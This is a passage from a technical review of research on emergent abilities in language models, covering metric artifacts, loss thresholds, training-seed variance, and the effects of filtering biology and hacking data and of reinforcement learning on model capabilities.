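Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Exact-match accuracy rose sharply with model size when the answers had four or five digits. When they scored the same outputs by edit distance, the improvement was steady. They also generated more test problems and found that even the smallest model was right more often than chance. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as the answers got longer, which the formula predicts. These results are good evidence that, at least for arithmetic, much of the apparent suddenness came from the scoring.

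"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also examined BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks from many contributors. The reasoning was that if jumps reflected changes in the models, they should appear under any reasonable metric. At most 5 of the 39 metrics showed any sign of them. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the 39 include several measures of gender bias, where nobody would expect a skill to appear. The stronger evidence comes from a list of jumps that Jason Wei had labelled by hand, over 92% of which occurred under two metrics. These were exact match and multiple-choice grade, which gives a point only if the model assigns its highest probability to the correct option. That percentage also depends partly on how often BIG-bench tasks use those two metrics.

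LaMDA's outputs were public, so Schaeffer and colleagues could rescore its answers. When they replaced multiple-choice grade with the Brier score, LaMDA's jumps disappeared. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the probability a model gives each option and the correct value (1 for the right option, 0 for the others).

Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately created jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. In one experiment, small networks compressed and reconstructed photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the researchers instead counted only the reconstructions with an error below a chosen cutoff, the score jumped. In another, larger networks were steadily better at recognising handwritten characters, but seemed to gain the ability suddenly when they had to identify several in a row without a mistake. These experiments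 show that a metric can produce a jump by itself, but not how often this happened in language models.

Schaeffer and colleagues claimed that some reported emergent abilities were mirages, not that language models never show them. They objected to calling a skill unpredictable when a different metric would have made it predictable but, as Havlík points out, not to all-or-nothing metrics themselves. They also warned that about 220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 model families give nearly 90,000 combinations, a few of which will look like jumps by chance.

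### Tasks that need the whole answer

One reply is that people often need the whole answer to be correct. A sum with one wrong digit is still wrong, and an exploit that fails at its last step does not gain access. If only complete success matters, a jump in complete successes has real consequences, even if accuracy on each part improved smoothly.

A finer metric is still useful if it helps someone predict the jump. In the table above, a forecaster who had tested the three smaller models could extend the trend in loss per digit and predict 64% accuracy for the largest. This works because every digit has a known correct value and contributes equally to the answer. Expert tasks rarely have such a measure. An exploit can take many forms, and the number of tokens it shares with a working example is a poor guide to whether it works. Knowing that there might be a measure that improves steadily and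 also tracks success does not help a forecaster until someone finds it.

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged part of this. They wrote that the best metric arguably depends on human preferences, and that they knew of no studies on whether people's judgments of quality have thresholds.

### Skills that stay at chance until the loss is low enough

A more direct challenge came from experiments where the turning point remained even with a continuous metric. Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text for *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). They gave the models 12 tests and plotted the scores against pretraining loss instead of size. Models with the same loss scored about the same, whether they were small and trained on a lot of text or larger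 and trained on less.

On eight of the tests, including reading comprehension and factual questions, scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise. These four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam, and a set of math word problems tested in both English and Chinese translation. Du and colleagues suspect that these four behaved differently because they were harder.

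Du and colleagues then rescored the two exams using the probability that the models gave to the correct option. This measure is continuous, but it also stayed flat until the loss fell to about 2.2. Although the Brier score improved earlier, they argue that this need not mean any progress on the exam. On a four-option exam whose correct answers are spread evenly over A, B, C and D, a model that always chooses A with certainty has an average Brier score of 1.5, where lower is better. A model that always gives each option 25% has a score of 0.75. Neither model uses the question, so a model can halve its Brier score just by becoming less confident.

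Du and colleagues think this also explains the smooth improvement in LaMDA. They calculated that only the largest LaMDA model had a better Brier score than random guessing. The calculation relies on an assumption about how Schaeffer and colleagues scaled the scores, so it is less certain than Du and colleagues' results on their own models.

Those results are strongest for the two exams, since the mathematics problems were scored only by exact match. The curve also bends more than it jumps, with scores rising gradually once the loss is below 2.2. That value, like any loss figure, applies only to the text it was measured on.

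A turning point in loss can be converted into a turning point in size. If the amount of training text is fixed and the loss is

L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^a

where L∞ is the part of the loss that no model can remove and N₀ and a are positive constants, then a skill that starts to appear at loss η needs a model with at least

N = N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/a)

parameters. A developer who has seen one model pass the turning point can use this to estimate how large another model must be, provided it trains on the same text. But η itself has to come from a model that has already passed it. If every model so far is at chance, nothing in their scores shows whether the skill will start to appear at a slightly lower loss or a much lower one.

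### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

Du and colleagues also noticed that a model can make the correct option more likely without getting better at choosing it, because the wrong options may become more likely too. For example, a model asked for the capital of Australia may first learn that the answer is an Australian city, which raises the probability of both Canberra and Sydney, and only later learn which is the capital. The loss on the correct answer improves throughout, but the exam score stays flat until the second stage. This could be why Wei and colleagues found that the loss improved before the scores did.

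In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) tested five families of open models, none larger than 13 billion parameters, on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they followed the calculation from the model's raw probabilities to its final score. The calculation starts with the probability the model gives the correct answer, out of everything it could write. The scoring program then divides this by the total probability of the listed options. Finally, it takes the option with the largest share as the model's answer and marks it right or wrong.

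On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the log probability of the correct answer rose with compute, with a correlation above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. Dividing the correct answer's probability by the total probability of all the options lowered that share to 40%. Marking each answer right or wrong weakened the correlation with compute further.

Whether a model answers a multiple-choice question correctly also depends on how it divides probability among the wrong options. If it gives the correct option a probability of 0.4 and each of three wrong ones 0.2, it answers correctly, but if it puts the remaining 0.6 on a single wrong option, it answers incorrectly. As an invented example, suppose the question asks for the capital of Australia. Over four model sizes, the probability of Canberra rises from 0.1 to 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, while that of Sydney goes from 0.05 to 0.25, 0.35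 and 0.3, with every other option lower. The models answer correctly, incorrectly, incorrectly and correctly, even though the probability of the right answer rises with each size.

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that shifts of probability from one wrong option to another do not cancel out over a large number of questions, because a shift affects accuracy only if one of the two options is close enough to compete with the right answer. The Brier score also depends on the wrong options, so it did not solve this problem, although it had removed the jumps in the 2023 paper. To predict accuracy, a forecaster would need to predict the probability of each wrong option on each question. That may be possible, because the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together. But for a given probability of the right answer, the probability of the wrong ones varied by many orders of magnitude.

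Averaging over questions can hide a trend. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) sorted the questions in six tests by how hard they were for models that had not yet reached the jump. As models grew, performance on the easiest questions rose, fell and then rose again, while performance on the hardest fell and then rose. In another invented example, four models of increasing size score 40%, 50%, 42% and 70% on the easy questions and 20%, 10%, 18% and 50% on an equal number of hard ones, so their overall scores are 30%, 30%, 30% and 60%. The overall score is flat until the jump, although performance on the hard questions had already started to improve in the third model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, lists mixing easy and hard questions as one way to create an apparent jump.

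### How often scores follow the loss

By 2025, researchers had proposed several formulas for predicting test scores from pretraining loss. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) checked how often such predictions work by re-examining the results of 46 tests from a study published the year before. On 18 of the tests (39%), the scores stayed close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. The other 28 fell into five groups: scores got worse as the loss improved, changed direction, were very noisy, had no trend, or stayed flat and then rose steeply. Lourie and colleagues call the last pattern breakthrough scaling.

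A forecaster who relied on the usual straight line would have been misled on most of these tests. But steep rises are only one of the five groups of failures, so it does not follow that 61% of skills appear suddenly.

Small differences in method could also change the pattern. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tests that two research groups both used. On one of them, CommonsenseQA, scores rose and fell in one group's results but followed a clean trend in the other's. The groups had trained different models and offered different numbers of answer options. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one group's results appeared to have no trend, but only because its models were too similar in loss. The trend was visible in the other group's results, which covered a wider range of losses. Lourie and colleagues caution that their data came from only two projects and that better methods might make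 scores more predictable.

*Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) compares ten variants of small language models trained with between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ FLOP. As compute increased, average scores rose clearly on eight benchmarks, fell on BoolQ, and stayed at chance on WinoGrande, a test of which person or thing a pronoun refers to. The average WinoGrande score at the largest budget was 50.8%, compared with 50% for guessing. In Du and colleagues' experiments, however, WinoGrande scores improved from the start.

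The two results may be compatible, because WinoGrande may have a turning point below the range Du and colleagues studied. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so their smallest models used about 10²⁰ FLOP, which is where the 2026 runs stop. This explanation is uncertain because the training data and some of the model designs differed. Still, whether a skill seems to improve gradually or only after a turning point can depend on which models researchers test.

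*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that models with the same pretraining loss have similar capabilities even if they differ in size, architecture or tokenizer, provided they trained on the same data. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites a correlation of about −0.95 between loss per character and test scores across 31 models and 12 benchmarks. This means that models with lower loss generally score higher, but it doesn't show when a particular skill will appear. The same paper describes a method that fine-tunes small models on a task to shift the point at which the skill appears, which gives researchers data from models that would otherwise still score at chance.

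### What a change of metric explains

Changing the metric explains most for tasks with long answers that must be exactly right, as in arithmetic. There, it shows that smaller models were making progress and gives forecasters a trend to extend. It explains less for multiple-choice exams, because the turning point that Du and colleagues found remains when researchers use the probability of the correct option. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that metrics account for some reported jumps but not all. It cites sharp changes in continuous metrics, in the loss on individual examples and in networks' internal representations during a single training run. Researchers can use a continuous metric to test whether a reported jump is robust, but according to the review, they do not yet know which jumps in behaviour reflect a real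 change in how the network works.

The choice of metric also has no bearing on where a skill came from. Wei's *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* says that emergent abilities are notable partly because they are hard to predict from smaller models, and partly because the people training the model did not explicitly specify them. A metric that produces a smoother curve weakens only the first reason.

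A better metric also cannot remove the effect of luck in training. Most of these studies trained each model only once, but *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found that some small models learn a task while others of the same size fail. A jump between two sizes may therefore partly reflect which runs happened to succeed.

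## Repeated training runs and the timing of a new skill

Two training runs with the same recipe can turn out differently because the parameters start at random values and the text usually comes in a random order. A number called the random seed fixes these choices. Researchers can train the same model with many seeds to check whether a jump in performance between two sizes is due to size or luck. They can also save copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training and look for when a skill appears.

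### Two clusters of models

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained small language models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers, which requires a method that works beyond the lengths seen in training. They varied the number of layers from 1 to 12 and, separately, the width of the layers. At each size, they trained 200 models with different random seeds.

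At many model sizes, some runs added the longer numbers well, others almost always failed, and few fell in between. The smallest models all failed. Successful runs first appeared in substantial numbers at three layers in one series and at a width of two attention heads in the other, which Zhao and colleagues interpret as the minimum capacity for the skill. From there, the share of successful runs and their average accuracy rose gradually with size, and most runs succeeded only in larger models.

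With only one training run per model size, a gradual change in the odds of learning a skill can look like a jump. In a hypothetical example, a model scores 90% if it has learned the skill and zero if it has not.

| Model size | Chance that a run learns the skill | Average score over many runs | Most likely score of a single run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 10% | 9% | 0% |
| Second | 35% | 32% | 0% |
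| Third | 65% | 59% | 90% |
| Largest | 90% | 81% | 90% |

A researcher who trains one model at each of the four sizes has a 71% chance of seeing a single clean jump from 0% to 90%, though not always between the same two sizes. The chance that some larger model fails where a smaller one succeeded is 25%. In the remaining cases, all four succeed or all four fail. The steady rise is visible only in the average over many runs.

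On a second task, counting upwards from one number to another, average accuracy fell and then recovered as the models got wider. Successful runs kept improving with width, but over part of the range a smaller share of runs succeeded. A developer who saw one larger model do worse might blame the design, even though a second run could have succeeded.

The two clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues rescored the addition models with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst token of each answer, so all-or-nothing scoring did not create them.

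Hundreds of training runs are practical only for tiny models. To get closer to a real language model, the researchers used the 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba. They reset its final attention layer and its output layer to random values, then trained it further on news text mixed with questions from the MMLU exam. They did 80 runs for each mixture. With 5% exam questions, most models scored near zero. With 10%, one cluster stayed near zero and another scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. Above 20%, every run scored around 25% or higher.

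A score near zero is worse than guessing and means that the model did not give its answer in the required form. So the skill that varied was largely the use of the answer format, not knowledge of the 57 subjects. The version with 1.5 billion parameters succeeded in every run at 10%, which fits the idea that size improves the odds, but it also went through the data five times instead of twice. The effect of the mixture is easier to isolate, because more practice on the exam raised the odds of success in a model of fixed size. Greater size did much the same in the addition experiment, so a jump between two models isn't enough to tell whether size or practice changed.

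In a third experiment, on English grammar, larger models applied one rule more consistently, but it was not always the correct one. The task was to turn statements such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into questions. The correct rule is to move the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front ("Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?"). A model can also learn to move whichever auxiliary verb comes first, which is wrong. Models with three layers mostly scored around 70%. With six layers, most of the 80 runs scored 100%, but some had learned the wrong rule and scored zero.

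### Transplanting attention patterns

Baherwani and colleagues looked for what changes inside models when a skill appears. They focused on attention heads, the parts of a language model that bring in information from earlier in the text. For each token, a head spreads a fixed amount of weight over that token and the ones before it, and copies information from each in proportion to its weight. These weights are the head's attention pattern. For instance, a head that always puts its weight on the previous token gives the model information about that token.

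Researchers use patching to test whether a part of the network matters for a result. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) gives an example in which a researcher runs the model on a sentence about the Eiffel Tower and records the activity of one component. The researcher then runs the model on a sentence about the Colosseum, replacing that component's activity with the recording. If the model now places the Colosseum in Paris, the component plays a causal part in recalling the city.

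The patching study used models from Pythia, a family of open language models trained on a large collection of English text. The models came in five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds at each size. Baherwani and colleagues tested four simple skills: copying a string, repeating a word from earlier in the text, continuing a numbered list, and working out that "Mary" should follow "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They dated each skill to the first checkpoint at which the model's most probable next token was correct.

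All ten runs at 160 million and at 410 million parameters learned to copy the string, but some of the smaller models never did. The runs that learned it did so at widely different points in training, and larger models learned it earlier on average. Within a single run, the probability of the right token stayed very low and then jumped between one checkpoint and the next. Even the same model learned to solve different examples of one task at different times.

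The researchers then transferred the attention patterns from the first successful checkpoint to the checkpoint just before it, leaving the rest of the earlier model unchanged. They tested each head separately, then transferred the patterns of the 16 heads with the largest effect together, which recovered most of the missing performance. In the copying task, one of these heads had learned to attend to the previous token and another to the token to be copied. Before the change, both had spread their attention almost evenly.

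So the earlier model could already use the information and mainly lacked the ability to find it. But the two checkpoints were at most 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000, so the transplant brought the skill forward by less than 1% of training. It doesn't show that a much earlier model would have lacked only that ability. The researchers also recorded the patterns on the same text they used for the test, so the transplant supplied the places to look in that text, which is most of what copying requires.

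Experiments on artificial data support the same explanation. In one task, a small network had to learn to compute each of 16 binary digits from a few digits of an earlier row, including which digits to use. When each digit depended on eight others, the network made almost no progress in 10,000 steps. It learned the task in under 1,000 when Baherwani and colleagues nudged its attention towards the correct positions. In a second task, they kept the rule the same but lengthened the row containing the relevant digits. The network took longer to begin improving as the row grew, and at 512 positions it made no progress in 10,000 steps. With the nudge, it began to improve after about 100 steps at every length.

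If this holds for more useful skills, those that require finding a few relevant details in a long text, such as the one unsafe line in a large program, should appear late and suddenly. Nobody has tested that, and Baherwani and colleagues leave open whether their results extend to larger models and more sophisticated skills.

### Sudden learning behind a smooth loss curve

Some sudden changes show up in the loss. Kendiukhov describes a 2022 study of 34 language models by Catherine Olsson and colleagues. After about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, every model with more than one layer abruptly improved at using earlier text to predict later text. At the same point, the models formed induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that whatever followed it will follow again.

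Most changes are harder to see. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, trained a model with 3.6 million parameters to write Shakespeare letter by letter. The loss curve showed no sudden change, but statistics on the model's vocabulary shifted abruptly when its output turned from fragments into real words. Steady improvement in spelling could produce such a jump, as with exact-match scoring of sums. Hong and Hong argue against this explanation because several continuous measures shifted together, but their evidence comes from one tiny model.

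*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) gives a stronger demonstration, again using addition. The researchers trained a 9-million-parameter model to add three-digit numbers, which requires carrying a one for some digits of the answer. When they grouped digits by how the loss on them changed during training, the groups matched positions in the answer (units, tens and so on), but none matched carrying. They then split each change in the loss by the direction in which training had moved the model's parameters. Along some directions, the loss on digits that needed a carry dropped together while the overall loss curve looked smooth. In one of the resulting groups, 97% of the digits needed a carry.

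The same method found groups of grammatical constructions in a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. However, it counts the sharpest bend in each curve as a breakthrough, no matter how slight, if the bend comes after the overall loss has levelled off. The evidence that the changes are abrupt therefore comes mostly from the shape of the curves, not from the number of breakthroughs. As in the quantization model, sudden changes that happen at different times don't show up in the overall loss.

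In the abrupt learning described here, the model keeps failing on its training data until the sudden improvement. This differs from grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples, bringing the training loss close to zero, and only much later suddenly becomes able to solve new ones.

Reinforcement learning can produce the same pattern in a much more capable model. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025), which uses "grokking" more loosely, tested a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters on a family of programming puzzles in an invented language. The model could not solve them in 128 attempts each, so rewarding only complete solutions taught it nothing. The researchers therefore first gave partial credit for each test a program passed, then switched to rewarding only full solutions. The model solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles for about 450 more training steps, after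 which its success rate rose sharply to nearly 100%.

At the default settings, those 450 steps came to about 350,000 attempts. Anyone checking the success rate during that time would have concluded that training had failed. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) gives a mathematical account of such plateaus, in which almost all the early signal comes from lucky guesses and is too random to teach the model much. The puzzle result is also a clear case of targeted training producing a sudden threshold.

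### How much larger models vary

The scores that developers usually publish vary much less between runs than these experiments might suggest. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) examined the same 50 Pythia runs and found that average accuracy was consistent across seeds. Only two runs stood out, and both had spikes in their training loss. Answers to individual questions were much less consistent, so models with similar average accuracy can get different questions right. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, two models of the same size typically scored about 0.5.

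Repeated runs of larger models are rare. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained ten models with 7 billion parameters on the same 210 billion tokens, changing only the starting values. The standard deviation of scores across the runs was less than one percentage point on most tests. But all ten models still scored at chance on MMLU, so the experiment could not show whether they would have risen above chance at the same time. A single run of a separate model with 13 billion parameters did rise above chance, quite suddenly, after about 800 billion tokens, and the jump also appeared on a continuous measure. *Physics of Language Models* (2025), by contrast, reports large differences in test accuracy between eight runs of a model with 1.3 billion parameters, even when all eight were trained on the data in the same order.

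There is also evidence that models learn skills in a fairly regular order. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tracked 91 simple tasks through the training of open models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. The models came from different developers, were trained on different text, and reached a given accuracy at different times. But they learned the tasks in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81, where 1 would mean an identical order. They learned copying first and multistep arithmetic much later.

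Liu and colleagues could also estimate the learning curve of a combined task, such as translating a word and then capitalising it, from the curves of tasks that the model represents in a similar way. This is limited as a forecast because the model must already have some of the skill. The method uses examples that the model answers correctly to find out how it represents a task.

For one basic ability, even the timing is predictable. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) fits a formula for the number of training steps before induction heads form:

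steps = A × B^−0.47 × C^−0.59

where B is the number of text passages in each step, C is their length and A is a constant. Passages four times as long cut the wait by more than half, and changing the seed made little difference. Nearly all text rewards this ability, which may be why every run finds it at about the same point. Luck probably matters more for skills that a model is only just large enough to learn, or that its training text seldom calls for.

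No one knows whether frontier models are subject to the same luck, because their developers train each large model only once. Researchers often train even much smaller models only once. *SPICE* (2026), a study of distributed training, used one seed per configuration and noted that other recent work does so too because of the cost. Frontier models may vary less, since larger models learned a given skill more reliably in most of these experiments, and further training gives a slow run more time to catch up. But the expert skills that interest safety researchers are new and therefore close to the limit of what the models can learn. These skills also draw on many abilities, so a run that missed any one of them would lack the skill.

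### Extrapolating from smaller runs

If luck does matter at the frontier, a developer who wants to predict the next model's skills needs two forecasts, the chance that the run learns the skill and how well the model performs if it does. Smaller models can supply both, provided that there are enough of them. Suppose each run has a probability q of learning the skill. Then n runs all fail with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, and failures in every one of them are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with any q up to

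q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This limit is 95% after a single failed run, which rules out almost nothing. It falls to 26% after ten failures and 1.5% after 200. A developer who tests one small model and finds no sign of a skill has therefore learned very little about whether models of that size can have it.

Developers can afford to repeat small runs. If a small model needs a hundredth of the compute of a large one, ten small runs cost a tenth as much as one large run. The developer can then measure how the share of runs that learn the skill changes with model size, and extend that trend to larger models. This works only above the minimum capacity for the skill, because below it every run fails and there is no trend to extend.

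Luck would also make a successful run less informative about other models. A developer who retrained a model on the same recipe could not assume that the new one had the same skills, so tests of the old model would be weak evidence about its replacement, even if their average scores were the same. A rival's model with a similar loss might lack a skill or have an extra one.

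## Experiments that add or remove specialised training

Researchers can find out where a skill came from by changing the specialised training, keeping everything else the same, and testing the model again. They have tried both leaving out text on one subject and adding practice on one kind of task.

### Leaving biology out of pretraining

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological weapons. To find that text, they had a language model list the technical terms in thousands of papers on dual-use biology, research that can serve both medicine and weapons. They then discarded every document that contained at least two of the terms, about 8% of the total. In a milder version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents in the last part of the training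 text, and those it classified as harmless were restored.

The main test, WMDP-Bio, has four-option questions about facts that are harmless in themselves but related to dangerous ones. Always choosing the longest option scores 46%, so the researchers dropped questions that other models had answered correctly from the options alone. They also used a second version in which the model never sees the options side by side, and its answer is the option to which it assigns the highest probability. Random guessing scores 25% on both versions.

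| Training text | Biology, options shown together | Biology, options scored separately | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.0% |
| Keyword filter throughout | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Keyword filter, with a classifier in the last part | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

When the answer options were scored separately, filtering lowered the models' scores on these facts to about the level of guessing but hardly changed their general scores. Models of this size had therefore learned the facts from a small share of the documents, and the remaining text did not make up for the loss.

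When the options were shown together, the filtered models kept at least half of their lead over guessing. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions explain some of this. In a failed experiment that fits this explanation, they fine-tuned filtered models on biology papers that a language model had rewritten to be false. The models' scores often went up, although the papers should not have taught them any correct answers.

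The researchers also tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on about 24,000 papers from the subject they had filtered out. The filtered models resisted this for the full 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as models that had learned the material in pretraining and had it suppressed in post-training. Even fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly undid the suppression, but it left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged. This suggests that the suppressed models still had the knowledge and the filtered models did not. The retraining used only 305 million tokens, less than 0.1% of the original training text, so a determined developer could probably restore much more.

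In a final test, the researchers gave the models a passage containing the answer to each question. The filtered models now did well, as did the unfiltered one. They lacked the facts but could still read about biology and use what they read. Filtering may therefore do little to prevent a skill in a model that can search the web, if the missing facts are easy to find.

WMDP-Bio tests knowledge rather than practical skill, and the models were far smaller than today's best. A larger model might infer some of the missing facts from general biology, but nobody has tested this in the same way.

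### Leaving hacking out of Kimi K3.1 Pro

Several developers, including OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, have mentioned filtering harmful content from their pretraining data. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed these statements in 2025 and found no precise details of what the developers had removed or how well the filtering had worked. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI has since published a comparison for hacking.

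Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 as an open-weight model, so anyone can download its parameters. According to the company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, it is the earlier Kimi K3 with much more post-training, including RL on hundreds of kinds of task at once. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports Moonshot's finding that the model became steadily better at exploiting security flaws as post-training increased. Moonshot traced this to security content in the data for mid-training, the stage between pretraining and post-training, and to security tasks in the RL mix, although Maier writes that nobody had trained the model to hack on purpose.

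Before releasing the model, Moonshot removed the cyber-related data and RL tasks but kept general coding, as AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports. It tested the result on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. For each flaw, the model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choosing. The scores appear in Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Kimi K3 had solved 33.3% of the tasks. A version of K3.1 Pro trained with the security data solved 90.5%, and the released version, trained without it, solved 81%. The share of the improvement that survived is

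(81.0 − 33.3) / (90.5 − 33.3) = 47.7 / 57.2 = 83%

or about five sixths.

The experiment did not cleanly separate security training from general training, so security training's share of the improvement may not be a sixth. Moonshot's filter probably missed some security data, and much of the coding data it kept is closely related to security. A model that practises fixing crashes, for example, learns about the same memory errors that many exploits use. K3.1 Pro also started from K3, so it presumably inherited whatever security knowledge K3 had. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that a US government adviser accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of an Anthropic model. If that is true, some of K3's security knowledge may have come from that model.

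An experiment that removes one kind of training also underestimates its effect if another kind teaches much the same thing. Suppose a model would score 33% with neither security practice nor other coding practice, 80% with either one, and 90% with both. Removing either one would leave 82% of the improvement. Moonshot reported only the result of removing the security practice. Training a version with security practice but little other coding practice would show how much the other coding practice mattered.

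The figure of five sixths also depends on the scoring, because allowing three attempts narrows the gaps between strong models. If all the tasks were equally hard and the attempts independent, the single-attempt success rates would be about 13% for K3, 54% with the security data and 43% without it, and only 72% of the improvement would have remained without that data. This calculation is rough because real tasks differ in difficulty, but it shows that the exact fraction means little.

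A different test might also have given a different answer. British and American government testers ran K3 on ExploitBench, which NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes as measuring whether a model can develop a complete exploit for a given flaw. K3 failed to run its own code on any of 41 tasks involving Chrome's JavaScript engine, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The strongest models in the comparison succeeded on an average of 20. These tasks are harder than Moonshot's, of which K3 had solved a third, and the filter's effect on tasks of this kind is unknown.

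Still, there is good reason to think that general training produced much of the capability. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* concluded that K3 trailed the best closed models more in reliability over long operations than in basic security knowledge. Long practice on ordinary software could well improve reliability, which fits the multiplicative account of thresholds and Anthropic's explanation of Mythos Preview.

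Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) later tested the released version on three simulated networks. It did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model from June 2026 (AISI, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). This confirms that the released model is good at hacking, but it doesn't show how much the filter reduced its skill, because AISI didn't compare it with the unfiltered version.

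### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability or reliability

The opposite experiment is to add training and check what the model gains. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether reinforcement learning lets a model solve problems it could not solve before, or only makes it solve the same problems more often.

They used a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 is the ordinary success rate. With a large k, even a problem that the model rarely gets right will usually count as solved. To estimate pass@k for one problem, the researchers generate n attempts, count the c correct ones, and calculate

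pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n are all wrong. If two of 256 attempts are correct, pass@1 is 0.8%, pass@128 is 75% and pass@256 is 100%.

In one experiment, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on 2,000 competition mathematics problems. They tested it on other problems from the same collection and on MATH500, a separate and easier set.

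| RL steps | Competition problems, 1 attempt | Competition problems, 256 attempts | MATH500, 1 attempt | MATH500, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

RL greatly increased success on the first attempt, but the original model could solve nearly all the same problems in 256 attempts. With more training, the number of competition problems the model could solve at all fell.

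RL can raise a model's average success rate while leaving it unable to solve some problems it could solve before, as an invented example with two problems shows. Before RL, the model solves one problem on 2% of attempts and the other on 1%, so with 256 attempts at each it would very probably solve both. RL rewards the successes that happen to occur during training. If it raises the first success rate to 80% and lowers the second to zero, average success on a single attempt rises from 1.5% to 40%, but the model can no longer solve the second problem.

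Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in programming and image questions, and in models with up to 32 billion parameters. On the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition, the original 7-billion-parameter model solved 23 given enough attempts. A version trained with RL solved 19, all among those 23.

With so many attempts, a model might reach the right number by luck, so the researchers read the reasoning behind the rarest successes. In a set of school mathematics problems, there were 25 that the original model solved, but in less than 5% of its attempts. For 24 of them, at least one correct answer came from sound reasoning. Luck is also unlikely to explain success in programming, where a solution has to pass a series of tests.

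They found a different result for distillation, in which a model trains on solutions written by a stronger one. A distilled model of the same size solved more problems than the original at every number of attempts. It had learned new methods from the stronger model, whereas a model trained with RL learns only from its own attempts.

RL still matters for capability thresholds despite these results. On MATH500, the model crossed one within 150 steps of RL, even though almost none of the problems became newly solvable. Anyone who needs the right answer on the first attempt would see a new skill. Some of the gain may have come from learning to format answers properly, because Yue and colleagues tested the original model without examples in the prompt and its output was often badly formatted.

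### Ways past the original model's limit

Yue and colleagues left open whether much more RL would take a model beyond what it could originally solve. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain why ordinary RL might get stuck. In a common method, the model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and the training program calculates for each attempt

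advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

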